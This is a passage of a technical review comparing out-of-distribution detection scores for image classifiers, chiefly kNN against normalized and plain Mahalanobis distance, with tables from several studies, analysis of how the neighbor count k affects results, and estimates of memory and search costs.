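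Sun and colleagues explain SSD+ differently. They suggest that ImageNet's many classes and more complex data make the Gaussian assumption less realistic, but they did not test this separately.

### Normalizing before fitting the Gaussians

Müller and Hein applied the same fix to the Mahalanobis score. Their version, Mahalanobis++, normalizes the training embeddings before computing the class means and covariance matrix, and normalizes each test input's embedding too. Nothing else changes, and the network needs no retraining.

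They tested it on the same 44 networks as kNN, with NINCO, SSB-hard, iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O as unfamiliar data. The table shows the average FPR95 over all 44.

| Unfamiliar data | kNN | Plain Mahalanobis | Normalized Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five datasets | 48.9% | 42.5% | 34.9% |
| NINCO only | 61.5% | 53.8% | 42.9% |

Even the plain score outperformed kNN on 35 of the 44 networks. The normalized score outperformed kNN on all 44 and the plain score on 41. The NINCO results are more reliable because most of the other datasets contain some objects from ImageNet classes, which a good detector should accept.

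On networks trained with SupCon, normalization turned a useless score into a competitive one:

| Familiar data and network | kNN | Plain Mahalanobis | Normalized Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 47.0% | 95.5% | 44.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | 22.5% | 78.7% | 17.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 19.5% | 81.8% | 18.6% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | 66.9% | 93.8% | 63.5% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 66.7% | 82.4% | 68.0% |

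Here kNN and the normalized score differ by at most five points, and kNN is slightly better in one case. Comparing kNN with the plain score on such networks mostly measures the effect of normalization, because only kNN uses it.

### Does normalization make the features more Gaussian?

Müller and Hein argue that it does, and they support this with three kinds of measurement.

The first concerns feature norms. If embeddings are Gaussian with mean μ and covariance S, their squared norm averages ‖μ‖² plus the sum of the variances in all directions. In high dimensions it usually stays close to that average. For example, with 1,024 independent directions of variance 1 and a mean of zero, the norm is about 32 with a standard deviation of only 0.7. When Müller and Hein drew samples from the Gaussians fitted to SwinV2-B, the transformer discussed earlier, the norms barely varied, whereas the norms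 of the model's real features vary widely.

For the second, they subtracted each class's mean from its embeddings, divided by the standard deviation, and plotted the quantiles against those of a Gaussian. Gaussian data would fall on a straight line. The embeddings from SwinV2-B and DeiT3-B, another transformer, had many more extreme values than a Gaussian would produce. Normalization brought both models' embeddings closer to the line in the plotted directions.

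Their third measurement tests the assumption that classes share a covariance. They computed the relative difference between each class's variance and the shared variance in each direction, squared it, and averaged over directions and classes. Normalization reduced this average from 0.26 to 0.12 for SwinV2-B and from 0.24 to 0.15 for DeiT3-B. Taking square roots, the typical mismatch for SwinV2-B fell from about 51% to 35%.

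The rejected familiar images were also less concentrated in particular classes after normalization. With the threshold set to reject 5% of familiar images, they came from 728 of the 1,000 classes, up from 634. A random 5% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images would cover about 920 classes, so some bias toward particular classes remains.

#### Length as a cause of errors

An experiment with SwinV2-B shows that embedding length affects the score. Müller and Hein multiplied the embeddings of all unfamiliar images by a constant and left the familiar ones unchanged. The detector flagged every unfamiliar image when they doubled the length, and none when they halved it or shrank it to zero.

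A vector of zeros passes as familiar because familiar embeddings are themselves far from their class means by this measure. Since S is computed from the training data, the squared Mahalanobis distance from a training embedding to its own class mean is, on average, exactly the number of dimensions, which is 1,024 for SwinV2-B. The threshold must be high enough to accept most familiar images, and the zero vector passes if its distance to even one class mean is below that threshold.

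This also explains some failures on simple synthetic images, whose embeddings are often short. In a set of 17 such tests, where failure means an FPR95 of at least 10%, the plain score failed 10 with SwinV2-B and the normalized score failed none. Normalization helped much less with a ConvNeXt-B trained only on ImageNet, reducing the number of failures from 16 to 15.

#### How well the explanation fits

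One group of networks supports the explanation well. Vision transformers trained with "augreg", a mix of data augmentation and regularization, have embeddings of nearly equal length and a variance mismatch of only 0.05. Normalization should do little for them, and it raised FPR95 from 25.7% to 28.3% for the base-size version pretrained on a larger ImageNet collection. The augreg2 variant started from the same pretrained network but had different final training. Its embeddings vary a lot in length, and normalization lowered its FPR95 from 54.2% to 38.2%.

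Across other networks, the mismatch poorly predicts how well the plain score works. A ConvNeXtV2-B had a mismatch of 0.23 and an FPR95 of 25.0%, while a vision transformer with a mismatch of 0.12 had an FPR95 of 47.1%. Unequal class variances therefore can't be the main cause of failure in every network.

Normalized embeddings can't be exactly Gaussian either, because they all lie on a sphere, whereas a Gaussian with an invertible covariance matrix spreads through the whole space. The Gaussian score evidently works even when the fit is rough, which weakens the argument from the failed normality tests.

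Müller and Hein also tested a Gaussian mixture model on normalized features, based on the method of Mukhoti and colleagues, which gives each class its own covariance matrix. Its average FPR95 was 56.3%, much worse than the 34.9% with a shared matrix. A likely reason is that each class has too little data to estimate its own matrix. In 1,024 dimensions a covariance matrix has about 525,000 distinct entries, and ImageNet has only about 1,200 training images per class. A shared matrix ignores differences in covariance between classes, but it can be estimated from all the training images together.

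### Why the two studies disagree

#### Ordinary ResNets

Normalization does not explain the results for ResNet-50 networks trained with cross-entropy. In Müller and Hein, the plain Mahalanobis score did better than kNN on such a network, with an FPR95 of 49.5% against 67.8%. Normalization made the Mahalanobis score slightly worse, at 52.0%. But in Sun and colleagues, kNN did better than Mahalanobis by almost 33 points.

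The choice of unfamiliar datasets doesn't explain this reversal. Half of the datasets in the 2022 study contain scenes, which the later study left out, but kNN's lead was smaller on those (30 and 20 points) than on the two datasets that both studies used, iNaturalist (37 points) and Textures (45 points). The Mahalanobis score's FPR95 on the two shared datasets totaled 152.8 points in 2022, but only 96.6 in the later study, even with OpenImage-O included.

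The remaining differences are in the networks and the code. The two ResNet-50s were trained with different recipes and classify ImageNet with 75.1% and 80.9% accuracy. The studies may also have used different versions of the Mahalanobis score, since the original combines several layers. Running both implementations on one checkpoint would show which difference matters.

#### SSD+

The SSD+ result is harder to reconcile with the later study, because SSD+ already normalizes features. It still trailed kNN by 25 points on ImageNet in the 2022 study, while normalized Mahalanobis led kNN by 2.5 points on a similar SupCon network in the later one. Differences in the datasets again can't account for all of this discrepancy. SSD+ had FPR95 values of 57.16% on iNaturalist and 36.37% on Textures, and their sum of 93.5 points is higher than normalized Mahalanobis's total of 79.8 for those two datasets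 plus OpenImage-O.

Sun and colleagues say SSD+ fits a Gaussian to each class, while Müller and Hein say it clusters the normalized embeddings with k-means, without using the labels, and then fits one covariance matrix around the cluster centers. With 100, 500 and 1,000 clusters, Müller and Hein's version had an FPR95 on NINCO between 65.7% and 67.8%. On the SupCon ResNet-50 in their main comparison, kNN had 65.8% and normalized Mahalanobis had 59.6%. Using clusters instead of classes may therefore raise FPR95 by several points, but not by 25.

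The results on CIFAR-10 conflict in the same way, but by a smaller margin. With CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data, Sun and colleagues measured an FPR95 of 38.83% for kNN and 45.50% for SSD+, so kNN's lead was not limited to easy datasets. The cause of these gaps is unclear from the published details.

#### Vision transformers

For vision transformers, whether nearest neighbors or a Gaussian model performs better depends on the exact checkpoint. The first row of the table gives the 2022 result on four datasets, and the other rows give the later results on five. All the checkpoints have the same base-size architecture, ViT-B/16.

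| Version of ViT-B/16 | kNN | Plain Mahalanobis | Normalized Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 38.0% | 63.2% | – |
| Original | 38.6% | 30.9% | 27.5% |
| Augreg | 54.3% | 25.7% | 28.3% |
| Augreg2 | 47.5% | 54.2% | 38.2% |
| MIIL | 45.0% | 47.1% | 30.4% |
| CLIP pretraining | 35.6% | 43.2% | 28.1% |
| Augreg, ImageNet only | 65.5% | 49.6% | 48.0% |

kNN performs better than the plain Mahalanobis score on three of the six later checkpoints and worse on the other three. The 2022 finding therefore isn't an anomaly, but it doesn't hold for vision transformers in general. A change in training can also improve one score's performance and worsen the other's. For the large vision transformer mentioned earlier, heavier augmentation and regularization raised kNN's FPR95 from 34.0% to 50.6% but lowered the plain Mahalanobis score's from 30.9% to 21.0%.

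Dataset choice may matter more here than it did for ResNets. In the 2022 study, kNN's lead was only 10 points on iNaturalist, where both scores did well, but around 30 points on Textures and both scene datasets.

Müller and Hein also set k to 1,000 for every ImageNet network, the value the 2022 study chose for its own. The Mahalanobis score has no such setting. Tuning k for each network might reduce kNN's deficit, but kNN would have to gain 14 points on average to match the normalized score.

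### Relative Mahalanobis, ViM and NNGuide

Several other scores add information to one of these distances. The figures below for them come from Müller and Hein.

#### Relative Mahalanobis distance

This score, introduced in 2021 for near-OOD inputs, fits one more Gaussian to all of the training data without regard to class. It then subtracts the squared distance under that Gaussian from the ordinary score:

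min_c (h − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h − μ_c) − (h − μ_0)ᵀ S_0⁻¹ (h − μ_0),

where μ_0 and S_0 are the mean and covariance of the whole training set. The difference works like a likelihood ratio, asking whether an input fits a particular class better than it fits the training data as a whole.

The subtraction removes directions that don't distinguish the classes. If all classes have the same mean in some independent direction, the variance around the class means equals the variance around the overall mean, and the two terms cancel. This reduces noise when an unfamiliar input resembles one of the classes, but the score can't detect an input that is unusual only in such a direction.

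The results fit this account. Without normalization, the relative score lowered average FPR95 on the near-OOD datasets from 62.5% to 58.8%, but raised it on the far-OOD datasets from 29.1% to 30.5%. With normalization, the relative score didn't help even on the near-OOD datasets, where its average FPR95 was 53.3%, compared with 52.9% for the ordinary normalized score.

#### ViM

ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, combines embeddings with the classifier's logits.

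1. Shift the embeddings to a new origin that depends on the classifier's weights and biases.
2. Find the D directions in which the training embeddings vary most. For embeddings of 2,048 numbers or more, D is 1,000.
3. Remove the part of a new embedding that lies in those directions. The length of what remains is the residual.
4. Multiply the residual by a constant α, chosen so that the result is on the same scale as the largest logits in the training data.
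5. Treat the result as the logit of an extra class, and apply softmax. The extra class's probability is the score.

Suppose α is 4 and an input has logits of 8, 1 and 0. With a residual of 1.5, the extra logit is 6 and its probability is 0.12. With a residual of 2.5, the extra logit is 10 and its probability is 0.88, so the input now looks unfamiliar even though the classifier's own logits haven't changed.

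Like the Mahalanobis score, ViM is sensitive to deviations in directions where the training data vary little. However, it treats all of those directions equally and accounts for distance in the other directions only through the logits. Its average FPR95 over the 44 networks was 41.9%, better than kNN and slightly better than the plain Mahalanobis score. On the SupCon ResNet-50, its FPR95 was poor, at 72.0%.

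#### NNGuide

NNGuide multiplies a neighbor score by an energy score. The neighbor score uses normalized features, and the energy score is negated so that higher values mean more familiar inputs. An input gets a high product only if it has both confident logits and close training examples. For ImageNet, NNGuide searches only 1% of the training embeddings and uses ten neighbors.

NNGuide improved average FPR95 from 48.9% for kNN alone to 44.8%. On the SupCon ResNet-50 it reached 41.9%, better than either kNN or normalized Mahalanobis. But because NNGuide multiplies by the energy score, it does worse when that score is bad. On a large DeiT3 trained only on ImageNet, FPR95 was 54.0% for kNN, 80.5% for energy and 72.5% for NNGuide.

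### Comparisons on smaller datasets and other tasks

The advantage of the normalized score is less consistent outside ImageNet. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, Müller and Hein tested eight networks and found an average FPR95 of 50.9% for kNN, 52.5% for plain Mahalanobis and 44.1% for the normalized score. Most of the gain came from the five pretrained networks. For a small SwinV2, FPR95 was 36.3% with kNN and 26.0% with the normalized score, but for a ResNet-34 the two were nearly tied at 74.5% and 74.4%.

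Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared 22 scores on networks trained on CIFAR and Tiny ImageNet. Normalization improved the Mahalanobis score in 93% of their comparisons with VGG-13, a convolutional network, and in 61% with vision transformers, but the normalized score was still rarely among the best. NNGuide did well on the convolutional networks, while ViM and other scores based on residuals did well on the transformers. On 47 ImageNet models, however, the normalized Mahalanobis score was best in 34% of comparisons, more often than any other score, while the unnormalized version was best in 6%.

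This independently supports normalizing before computing Mahalanobis distances. It doesn't show whether normalized Mahalanobis distance is better than kNN, because plain kNN was not among the 22 scores.

*Don't Collapse Your Features* compares kNN with Mahalanobis distance on one CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. Cosine kNN had an average AUROC of 89.7%, compared with 67.9% for Mahalanobis. Again, only kNN benefited from normalization, because cosine distance ignores feature length and the paper's Mahalanobis baseline does not. The network's accuracy was also low, at 87.1%. The paper's own method, described earlier, uses normalized Mahalanobis distances but also learned from unfamiliar examples, so comparing it with kNN isn't fair either.

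When the embeddings contain little usable information, the choice of score hardly matters. In the materials benchmark described earlier, Yu and colleagues found mean AUROCs of 51.2% for kNN, 51.3% for Mahalanobis and 50.9% for a residual-only version of ViM.

### Rescaling or class means?

Normalized Mahalanobis differs from kNN in two ways. It rescales directions by their variance, and it measures distance to one point per class instead of to individual examples. A comparison that changes both at once can't show which difference helps.

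Whitening, which means multiplying every embedding by S^(−1/2), can separate the effect of rescaling directions from the effect of assuming that classes are Gaussian. After whitening, the training data vary equally in all directions around their class means, and the Euclidean distance between two embeddings equals the Mahalanobis distance between the original embeddings. A kNN detector run on whitened features would therefore rescale directions without assuming that classes are Gaussian.

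Müller and Hein did not include this detector but did include the opposite combination, a cosine score that measures the angle between an input and one reference vector per class, with no rescaling. This score did better than kNN on NINCO with all 44 networks. The table groups the average FPR95 on NINCO by the two differences.

| | Neighbors | One vector per class |
|---|---|---|
| No rescaling | 61.5% (kNN) | 53.1% (cosine) |
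| Rescaling | Whitened kNN, not included | 42.9% (normalized Mahalanobis) |

If the reference vectors are close to the class means, replacing neighbors with class vectors accounts for about 8 points of the 19-point gap between kNN and normalized Mahalanobis, and rescaling accounts for about 10. The split could differ if the rescaling were done first, and a better k might reduce the 8 points attributed to replacing neighbors.

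A single class mean can do better than thousands of stored examples, possibly because the stored examples are noisy. Each one deviates randomly from the class mean, and these deviations add to its distance from every new input. In the earlier example with 20 wide directions, the average squared distance to a stored example was 40, and half of that came from the stored example's own deviations. A class mean averages these deviations away. It also loses any real structure within the class, such as separate groups of front and side views, but on these networks that loss seems to matter less than the noise.

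Whitening could make the noise worse for kNN, because it gives directions with almost no variance the same weight as all the others. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found a related effect in the Mahalanobis score. On convolutional networks, projecting the embeddings onto their main directions of variation before computing the score improved it in 50 of 64 comparisons. An informative test of whitened kNN would therefore also vary how many low-variance directions it keeps. If whitened kNN's FPR95 on NINCO came close to 43%, rescaling would explain most of the Gaussian model's advantage, and kNN could gain that much without assuming any shape for the classes.

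## How the choice of k changes the score

The number k determines how many stored embeddings must lie near an input for it to pass as familiar. With k = 1, one nearby embedding is enough, even if it comes from an image that doesn't belong in the training set. With a very large k, the k nearest embeddings extend beyond the input's surroundings and may come from several classes.

Both problems appear in the five-point example after adding a query at 88 degrees, next to the isolated stored vector at 90 degrees.

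| k | r_k for the query at 8° | r_k for the query at 50° | r_k for the query at 88° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.68 | 1.12 |
| 4 | 0.21 | 0.77 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 1.31 | 0.85 | 1.39 |

With k = 1, the query at 88 degrees looks as familiar as the one at 8 degrees, and the threshold of 0.2 accepts both. With k = 2, the distance for the 88-degree query rises to 1.12, and the detector flags it. The distances can't determine which result is right, because that depends on what the vector at 90 degrees represents. The detector should flag the query if that vector is a corrupted photograph, but accept it if the vector is the only stored example of a rare but genuine kind of input.

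With k = 5, r_k is the distance to the farthest vector in the bank, so the query at 50 degrees looks more familiar than the one at 8 degrees, which is inside a group. Distances grow with k, so each value of k needs its own threshold. For example, r_k for the query at 8 degrees already exceeds 0.2 at k = 4.

An image that doesn't belong in the data can make similar inputs look familiar. For example, if someone filed a photograph of a teacup under "truck", other teacups may pass as familiar when k = 1. The wrong label alone doesn't affect the search, because the detector ignores labels.

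### When k changes the ranking

If familiar embeddings vary in d independent ways and their density is even around each input, then r_k, the distance from an input to its kth nearest neighbor, grows in proportion to k^(1/d). With d = 10, r_50 is about 1.5 times r_1 for every input, so the ranking of inputs stays the same. Changing k alters the ranking only through chance or because the density around some inputs is uneven.

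Random variation in r_k is fairly small, roughly 1/(d√k) of its value. For d = 10, that is about 10% at k = 1 and 1.4% at k = 50. If unfamiliar inputs typically have twice the distance of familiar ones, even 10% does little harm. An out-of-place stored image is more damaging, because it can reduce r_1 from a large value to almost zero.

### The values Sun and colleagues chose

Sun and colleagues tried ten values of k: 1, 10, 20, 50, 100, 200, 500, 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000. They chose a different one for each training set.

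| Training data | Chosen k | Images per class | k as a share of one class | k as a share of the memory bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 5,000 | 1% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 500 | 40% | 0.4% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | about 1,280 | 78% | 0.08% |

These choices of k are not a fixed share of the class size. They are closer together as shares of the whole bank, but still differ by a factor of five. The grid is also coarse, so the true optimum on ImageNet could lie anywhere between 500 and 3,000.

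Surprisingly, k = 1,000 works on ImageNet, even though the smallest classes have only 732 training images. For an image from one of those classes, at least 268 of the 1,000 neighbors belong to other classes. This does little harm, possibly because ImageNet has many similar classes, including more than a hundred dog breeds, so neighbors from another class can still be close.

The error bound of Zhao and Lai, discussed earlier, describes the same trade-off. The term (k/n)^(1/d) grows with k because the patch gets larger, while √(1/k) shrinks because a larger count is less noisy. For n = 50,000 and d = 10, their sum is smallest at k ≈ 89 and hardly changes between 50 and 200. For d = 511, the sum keeps falling until k equals the size of the training set, where the score is useless. The bound also leaves out unknown constants that would move the minimum, so it can't be used to choose k.

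### Smaller memory banks need a smaller k

If the memory bank keeps a random 1% of the training embeddings, k has to shrink by the same factor. A region that held 1,000 of ImageNet's 1.28 million embeddings holds about 10 of the remaining 12,800. If k stayed at 1,000, the region would have to grow to hold 8% of the bank, as many embeddings as 78 classes have in the reduced bank. Sun and colleagues therefore scaled k with the bank, and their tests confirmed that the best value fell from 1,000 to 10.

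A value of k therefore means little without the size of the bank. *A Mixture of Exemplars Approach for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection with Foundation Models* (Mannix and Bondell, 2023) uses k = 1 both with all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and with 40 representative ones. If the 40 were a random sample, k = 1 among them would correspond to a k of about 1,250 in the full bank.

### Measured sensitivity to k

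Mannix and Bondell write that k = 1 with the full training set generally gives the best results, but they cite Sun and colleagues, who actually chose values from 50 to 1,000. Mannix and Bondell's own results show that k = 1 can work well with a strong encoder. Using unmodified embeddings from DINOv2, a vision transformer pretrained without labels, they got an AUROC of 95.8% on near-OOD data and 98.1% on far-OOD data with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data. They report no results for other values of k.

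Other studies did vary k, and several found that it made little difference. *Nearest Neighbor Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Remote Sensing Scene Classification* (2023) tested eight values from 1 to 200 on classifiers of aerial and satellite images, and found that AUROC was almost independent of k in all four experiments.

*Beyond Known Fakes* (2025) presents a method that detects AI-generated images by comparing their embeddings with a reference set. Accuracy was stable for k = 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, but clearly lower for k = 1. The paper attributes the drop to outliers in the reference set, which gave some generated images a close neighbor and made them hard to tell from real ones.

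Small values of k worked better in *Far Away in the Deep Space* (2022), which detects unexpected objects in road scenes. It stores an embedding for each location in an image instead of one for the whole image. Performance fell once k exceeded 3, with both a convolutional network and a transformer. One plausible reason is that some ordinary parts of a road scene have few close matches among the stored embeddings, so a larger k makes them look unfamiliar.

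Small values of k also did slightly better in the materials benchmark of Yu and colleagues. Their cosine score uses only the nearest embedding, so it is equivalent to kNN with k = 1. Mean AUROC fell from 53.1% with that score to 51.2% with 20 neighbors and 50.8% with 50. Part of the decline may come from the small banks. The smallest dataset has 1,265 materials, so 50 neighbors are at least 4% of its bank, a much larger share than Sun and colleagues used. All three results are close to chance, so none of these values would have made the detector useful.

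Many comparisons use a single k without testing others, as Bhatti and colleagues did with k = 5 and Müller and Hein did with k = 1,000. The flat curves in the remote sensing study suggest that this often hurts kNN's performance little, but that may not hold for an untested encoder.

### The k-th distance or the mean of k distances

The mean of the k smallest distances gives some weight to the closest neighbors, so an isolated stored vector affects it more than it affects r_k. With k = 2, the query at 88 degrees looks slightly more familiar than the one at 50 degrees by the mean (0.58 against 0.60), but much less familiar by r_2 (1.12 against 0.68).

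Such reversals seem to be uncommon in practice, since the two scores did about equally well in Sun and colleagues' ImageNet comparison. One would expect this where density is fairly even. If r_k grows in proportion to k^(1/d), the mean of the first k distances is about d/(d + 1) times r_k, or 91% of r_k for d = 10. This factor is the same for every input, so the ranking doesn't change.

The comparison used the best k for each score, so it doesn't show that the scores perform equally well at the same k. A mean over k neighbors averages the distances r_1 through r_k, so its best k may be larger.

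### Classes of unequal size

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each have the same number of images in every class, and ImageNet's classes are nearly equal in size. Datasets used in practice often have a few large classes and many small ones, so a single k may not suit every class.

Suppose one class has only 20 stored examples and k is 50. At least 30 of the 50 neighbors of any input from that class then come from other classes. If the class is tight and well separated, r_50 is the distance to the 30th closest example from another class, even if the input is almost identical to all 20 examples from its own.

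For instance, members of the rare class might lie 0.1 apart, with the nearest other class 0.9 away. If r_50 is usually about 0.3 for common classes, a threshold of 0.4 flags every member of the rare class. This would barely change the overall error rate. If the class makes up 0.1% of familiar inputs, flagging all of its members adds only 0.1 percentage points to the 5% of familiar inputs that the detector is allowed to reject.

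Choosing k = 10 would fix this example, because the ten nearest neighbors could all come from the rare class. But a smaller k also lets a group of ten corrupted images count as familiar. The detector cannot distinguish a small group of images showing a rare disease from a small group produced by a broken camera.

*MARVEL* (2026) tested detectors on medical images with unequal class sizes. The largest class had 50 times as many images as the smallest, which had 4 in one dataset, 72 in another and 170 in a third. The kNN and Mahalanobis scores performed worst overall. The paper attributes this to rare classes and unfamiliar inputs both occupying sparse regions, especially when the unfamiliar inputs are near-OOD. *MARVEL* uses maximum softmax probability instead.

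A poor choice of k can't fully explain that result, because the Mahalanobis score, which doesn't use k, also failed. An encoder trained on only four examples of a class may never learn to group them, in which case even r_1 can be large for a familiar input.

Another option is to search within one class at a time, as *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* does with logit vectors instead of penultimate embeddings. Examples from other classes then can't affect the distance, but k can't exceed the number of examples in the smallest class. The distances also need some adjustment for class size, because a k of 10 covers half of a class of 20 but only 1% of a class of 1,000.

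### The local outlier factor

A threshold on r_k treats all regions alike, even if some classes are more tightly clustered than others. The local outlier factor (LOF), which Breunig and colleagues introduced in 2000, instead compares the density around an input with the density around its neighbors.

1. For each stored embedding o, find r_k(o), the distance to its own k-th neighbor in the bank.
2. For an input p and each of its k nearest stored embeddings o, take the larger of r_k(o) and the distance from p to o. This is the reachability distance. It prevents one very close neighbor from dominating the result.
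3. Average the k reachability distances and take the reciprocal. This is the local density of p. Compute it for the stored embeddings in the same way.
4. Divide the average local density of p's neighbors by the local density of p.

A result near one means the input's surroundings are about as dense as its neighbors'. A much larger result suggests an outlier. The table gives four invented cases, in which all of an input's neighbors have the same average reachability distance.

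| Input | Its average distance | Its neighbors' average distance | LOF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, in a loose class | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.0 |
| Unfamiliar, near a tight class | 0.30 | 0.10 | 3.0 |
| Familiar, at the edge of a very tight class | 0.06 | 0.03 | 2.0 |
| Unfamiliar, in a sparse region | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.5 |

LOF ranks the inputs correctly only in the first two cases, and plain distance only in the last two. LOF fails there because it divides by the neighbors' distances, which exaggerates small deviations in very tight classes and makes remote inputs look ordinary if their neighbors are also isolated.

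Sun and colleagues compared LOF with kNN on a CIFAR-10 network trained with SupCon. LOF had an average FPR95 of 40.06%, against 11.07% for kNN. Their AUROCs were much closer, at 93.47% and 97.93%. LOF therefore ranked most pairs of familiar and unfamiliar images correctly, but it probably gave some familiar images very high scores, which raised the threshold. The tight classes that SupCon produces could cause this, as in the third case above, but Sun and colleagues did not examine the reason.

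The test also favored kNN, because CIFAR-10's classes are the same size, which leaves LOF little unevenness to correct, and because Sun and colleagues list only one setting for LOF, k = 50. In the materials benchmark, LOF with k = 20 had a mean AUROC of 52.6%, slightly better than kNN with the same k. Neither result shows how LOF performs on an image classifier with very unequal classes, where it should help most.

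### Choosing k without the test data

Familiar data can be used to set the threshold, but not to find which k best detects unfamiliar inputs. A threshold at the 95th percentile of familiar scores flags 5% of familiar inputs for every k. Choosing k therefore requires data that can stand in for the unfamiliar inputs.

#### Artificial outliers

Sun and colleagues chose k with a validation method from Hendrycks and colleagues, which makes artificial outliers by altering familiar images, for example by averaging two images or shuffling the patches of one. The user then picks the k that best separates the altered images from ordinary ones. On ImageNet, the k chosen this way was also the best on the four test datasets.

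That agreement is encouraging, but most of those datasets would now count as far-OOD. Shuffling a photograph of a truck changes it in a different way than replacing the truck with a pickup, so a k that suits shuffled images may be a poor choice for near-OOD inputs such as pickups.

*Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026) proposes a general framework for this problem and applies it to five detectors, including kNN. kNN is among the easiest to tune because k is its only parameter, whereas one of the others, which reshapes the network's activations before scoring, has seven.

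#### Held-out unfamiliar data

OpenOOD v1.5 uses real images for validation. For CIFAR, Zhang and colleagues set aside 1,000 familiar test images and 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images from 20 categories that don't appear in the test data. For ImageNet, they set aside 5,000 familiar images and 1,763 from OpenImage-O. Their software tries each setting of a detector on these images, then runs the final test with the setting that had the highest AUROC.

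The images used to choose k are separate from the test images, but both sets include images from Tiny ImageNet and OpenImage-O. The chosen k may therefore work better on those collections than on the unfamiliar inputs a deployed classifier receives.

#### Tuning on the test

Zhang and colleagues introduced the validation images because researchers had chosen the settings for several earlier detectors on the test data, which makes results look too good. Suppose ten values of k all have a true FPR95 of 40%, but each measurement has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The lowest of the ten measurements will average about 37%, although no value of k is better than the others.

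For kNN this effect is probably smaller, because neighboring values of k give similar scores on the same images and their errors are not independent. Choosing a separate k for each test dataset is a more serious problem, because it uses information about the unfamiliar inputs that wouldn't be available in deployment.

*Neighborhood density estimation using space-partitioning based hashing schemes* (2025) compares 18 outlier detection methods on almost 1,000 datasets, tuning k between 1 and 100 for kNN, LOF and ten related scores. Sun and colleagues chose values outside that range for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, so limits on k from smaller datasets don't necessarily carry over to larger ones.

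With labeled familiar data, a user can at least check whether k is too large for rare classes. For each candidate k, the user can set the usual threshold and measure what fraction of held-out inputs the detector flags in each class. If it flags 5% overall but nearly all of one class, k is probably too large for that class, or the encoder has not learned the class well.

### Adapting k to the data

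A method can let the neighborhood size vary instead of using one k everywhere. *Mind the Gap* (2026) does this for detecting anomalous sounds. It starts from scores that, like LOF, adjust for the density around each stored example, and replaces their fixed-size neighborhood with one that stops at the edge of the local cluster.

For each stored example, the method sorts the distances to its neighbors and divides each distance by the next one. The distances rise smoothly within a cluster, but the first neighbor outside it is much farther away, so the ratio drops sharply there. For the stored vector at 0 degrees in the five-point example, the distances are 0.09, 0.17, 0.35 and 1.41, which give ratios of 0.50, 0.50 and 0.25. The drop comes at the last ratio, so the neighborhood should include the vectors at 5, 10 and 20 degrees but not the one at 90.

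This method needs no labels or training, and it could help when classes differ in size, because a rare class would get a small neighborhood. But it doesn't identify isolated examples. For the vector at 90 degrees, the distances are 1.15, 1.29, 1.35 and 1.41, and the ratios are all about 0.9 or higher. None of them marks the edge of a cluster, because even the first neighbor lies outside any cluster. The method also adapts the neighborhoods of stored examples, so its results don't directly show how an adaptive k would affect r_k on an image classifier.

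If k differs between inputs, their distances are no longer comparable, since r_k grows with k. *Quantifying Statistical Significance of Deep Nearest Neighbor Anomaly Detection via Selective Inference* uses the score

log r_k − (log k)/d,

in which the second term cancels the expected growth of k^(1/d). With a fixed k, the correction shifts every score by the same amount and changes no decisions. With a varying k, it matters, and it requires an estimate of d.

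Trying several values of k on the same input can also raise the number of false alarms. If a detector used ten values, each with a 5% false alarm rate, and flagged an input whenever any of them exceeded its threshold, it could wrongly flag up to 50% of familiar inputs. The actual rate would be lower because the ten distances are closely related, but still above 5%. The selective inference method accounts for this by controlling the probability of a false detection, whether the user fixes k in advance or a heuristic selects it.

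## Memory and search costs

A kNN detector must store its memory bank and search it for every new input, whatever the value of k. Most other scores avoid this because they need at most a summary of the training data.

### The arithmetic for ImageNet

A ResNet-50 embedding of 2,048 numbers takes about 8 KB at four bytes per number, so storing the embeddings of all 1,281,167 ImageNet training images takes about 10.5 GB.

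For normalized embeddings, the squared distance is 2 − 2u·v, so comparing an input with one stored embedding takes 2,048 multiplications, and comparing it with the whole bank takes about 2.6 billion. The network's forward pass, which turns the image into an embedding, takes about 4 billion, so an exact search increases the arithmetic by roughly two-thirds.

The Mahalanobis score needs far less memory than a nearest-neighbor score. A thousand class means take 8 MB and the shared covariance matrix takes 17 MB, about 25 MB in total. If the code whitens the class means in advance and whitens each input once, scoring an input takes about 6 million multiplications.

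The number of multiplications only roughly predicts search time, because the processor also has to read the bank from memory. An RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card, reads about 940 GB per second, so one pass through 10.5 GB takes about 11 ms, far longer than the multiplications. A single pass can serve a hundred inputs if they arrive together. Search therefore takes the most time per image when inputs come one at a time, as they do from a robot's camera.

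### Measured times

Sun and colleagues timed several scores on the same ImageNet ResNet-50, trained with cross-entropy.

| Score | Time per image | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 7.04 ms | 66.95% |
| kNN, full memory bank | 10.31 ms | 54.68% |
| kNN, random 1% of the bank | 7.04 ms | 54.32% |
| Mahalanobis | 35.83 ms | 87.43% |

They searched with Faiss, an open-source nearest-neighbor library, and used its exact method, which compares the input with every stored embedding. The full search added 3.27 ms, or 46%. Reading 10.5 GB in that time would require more than 3 TB per second, so they probably searched for several images at once or used several cards. Changing k hardly affected the speed as long as k stayed below about 1,000.

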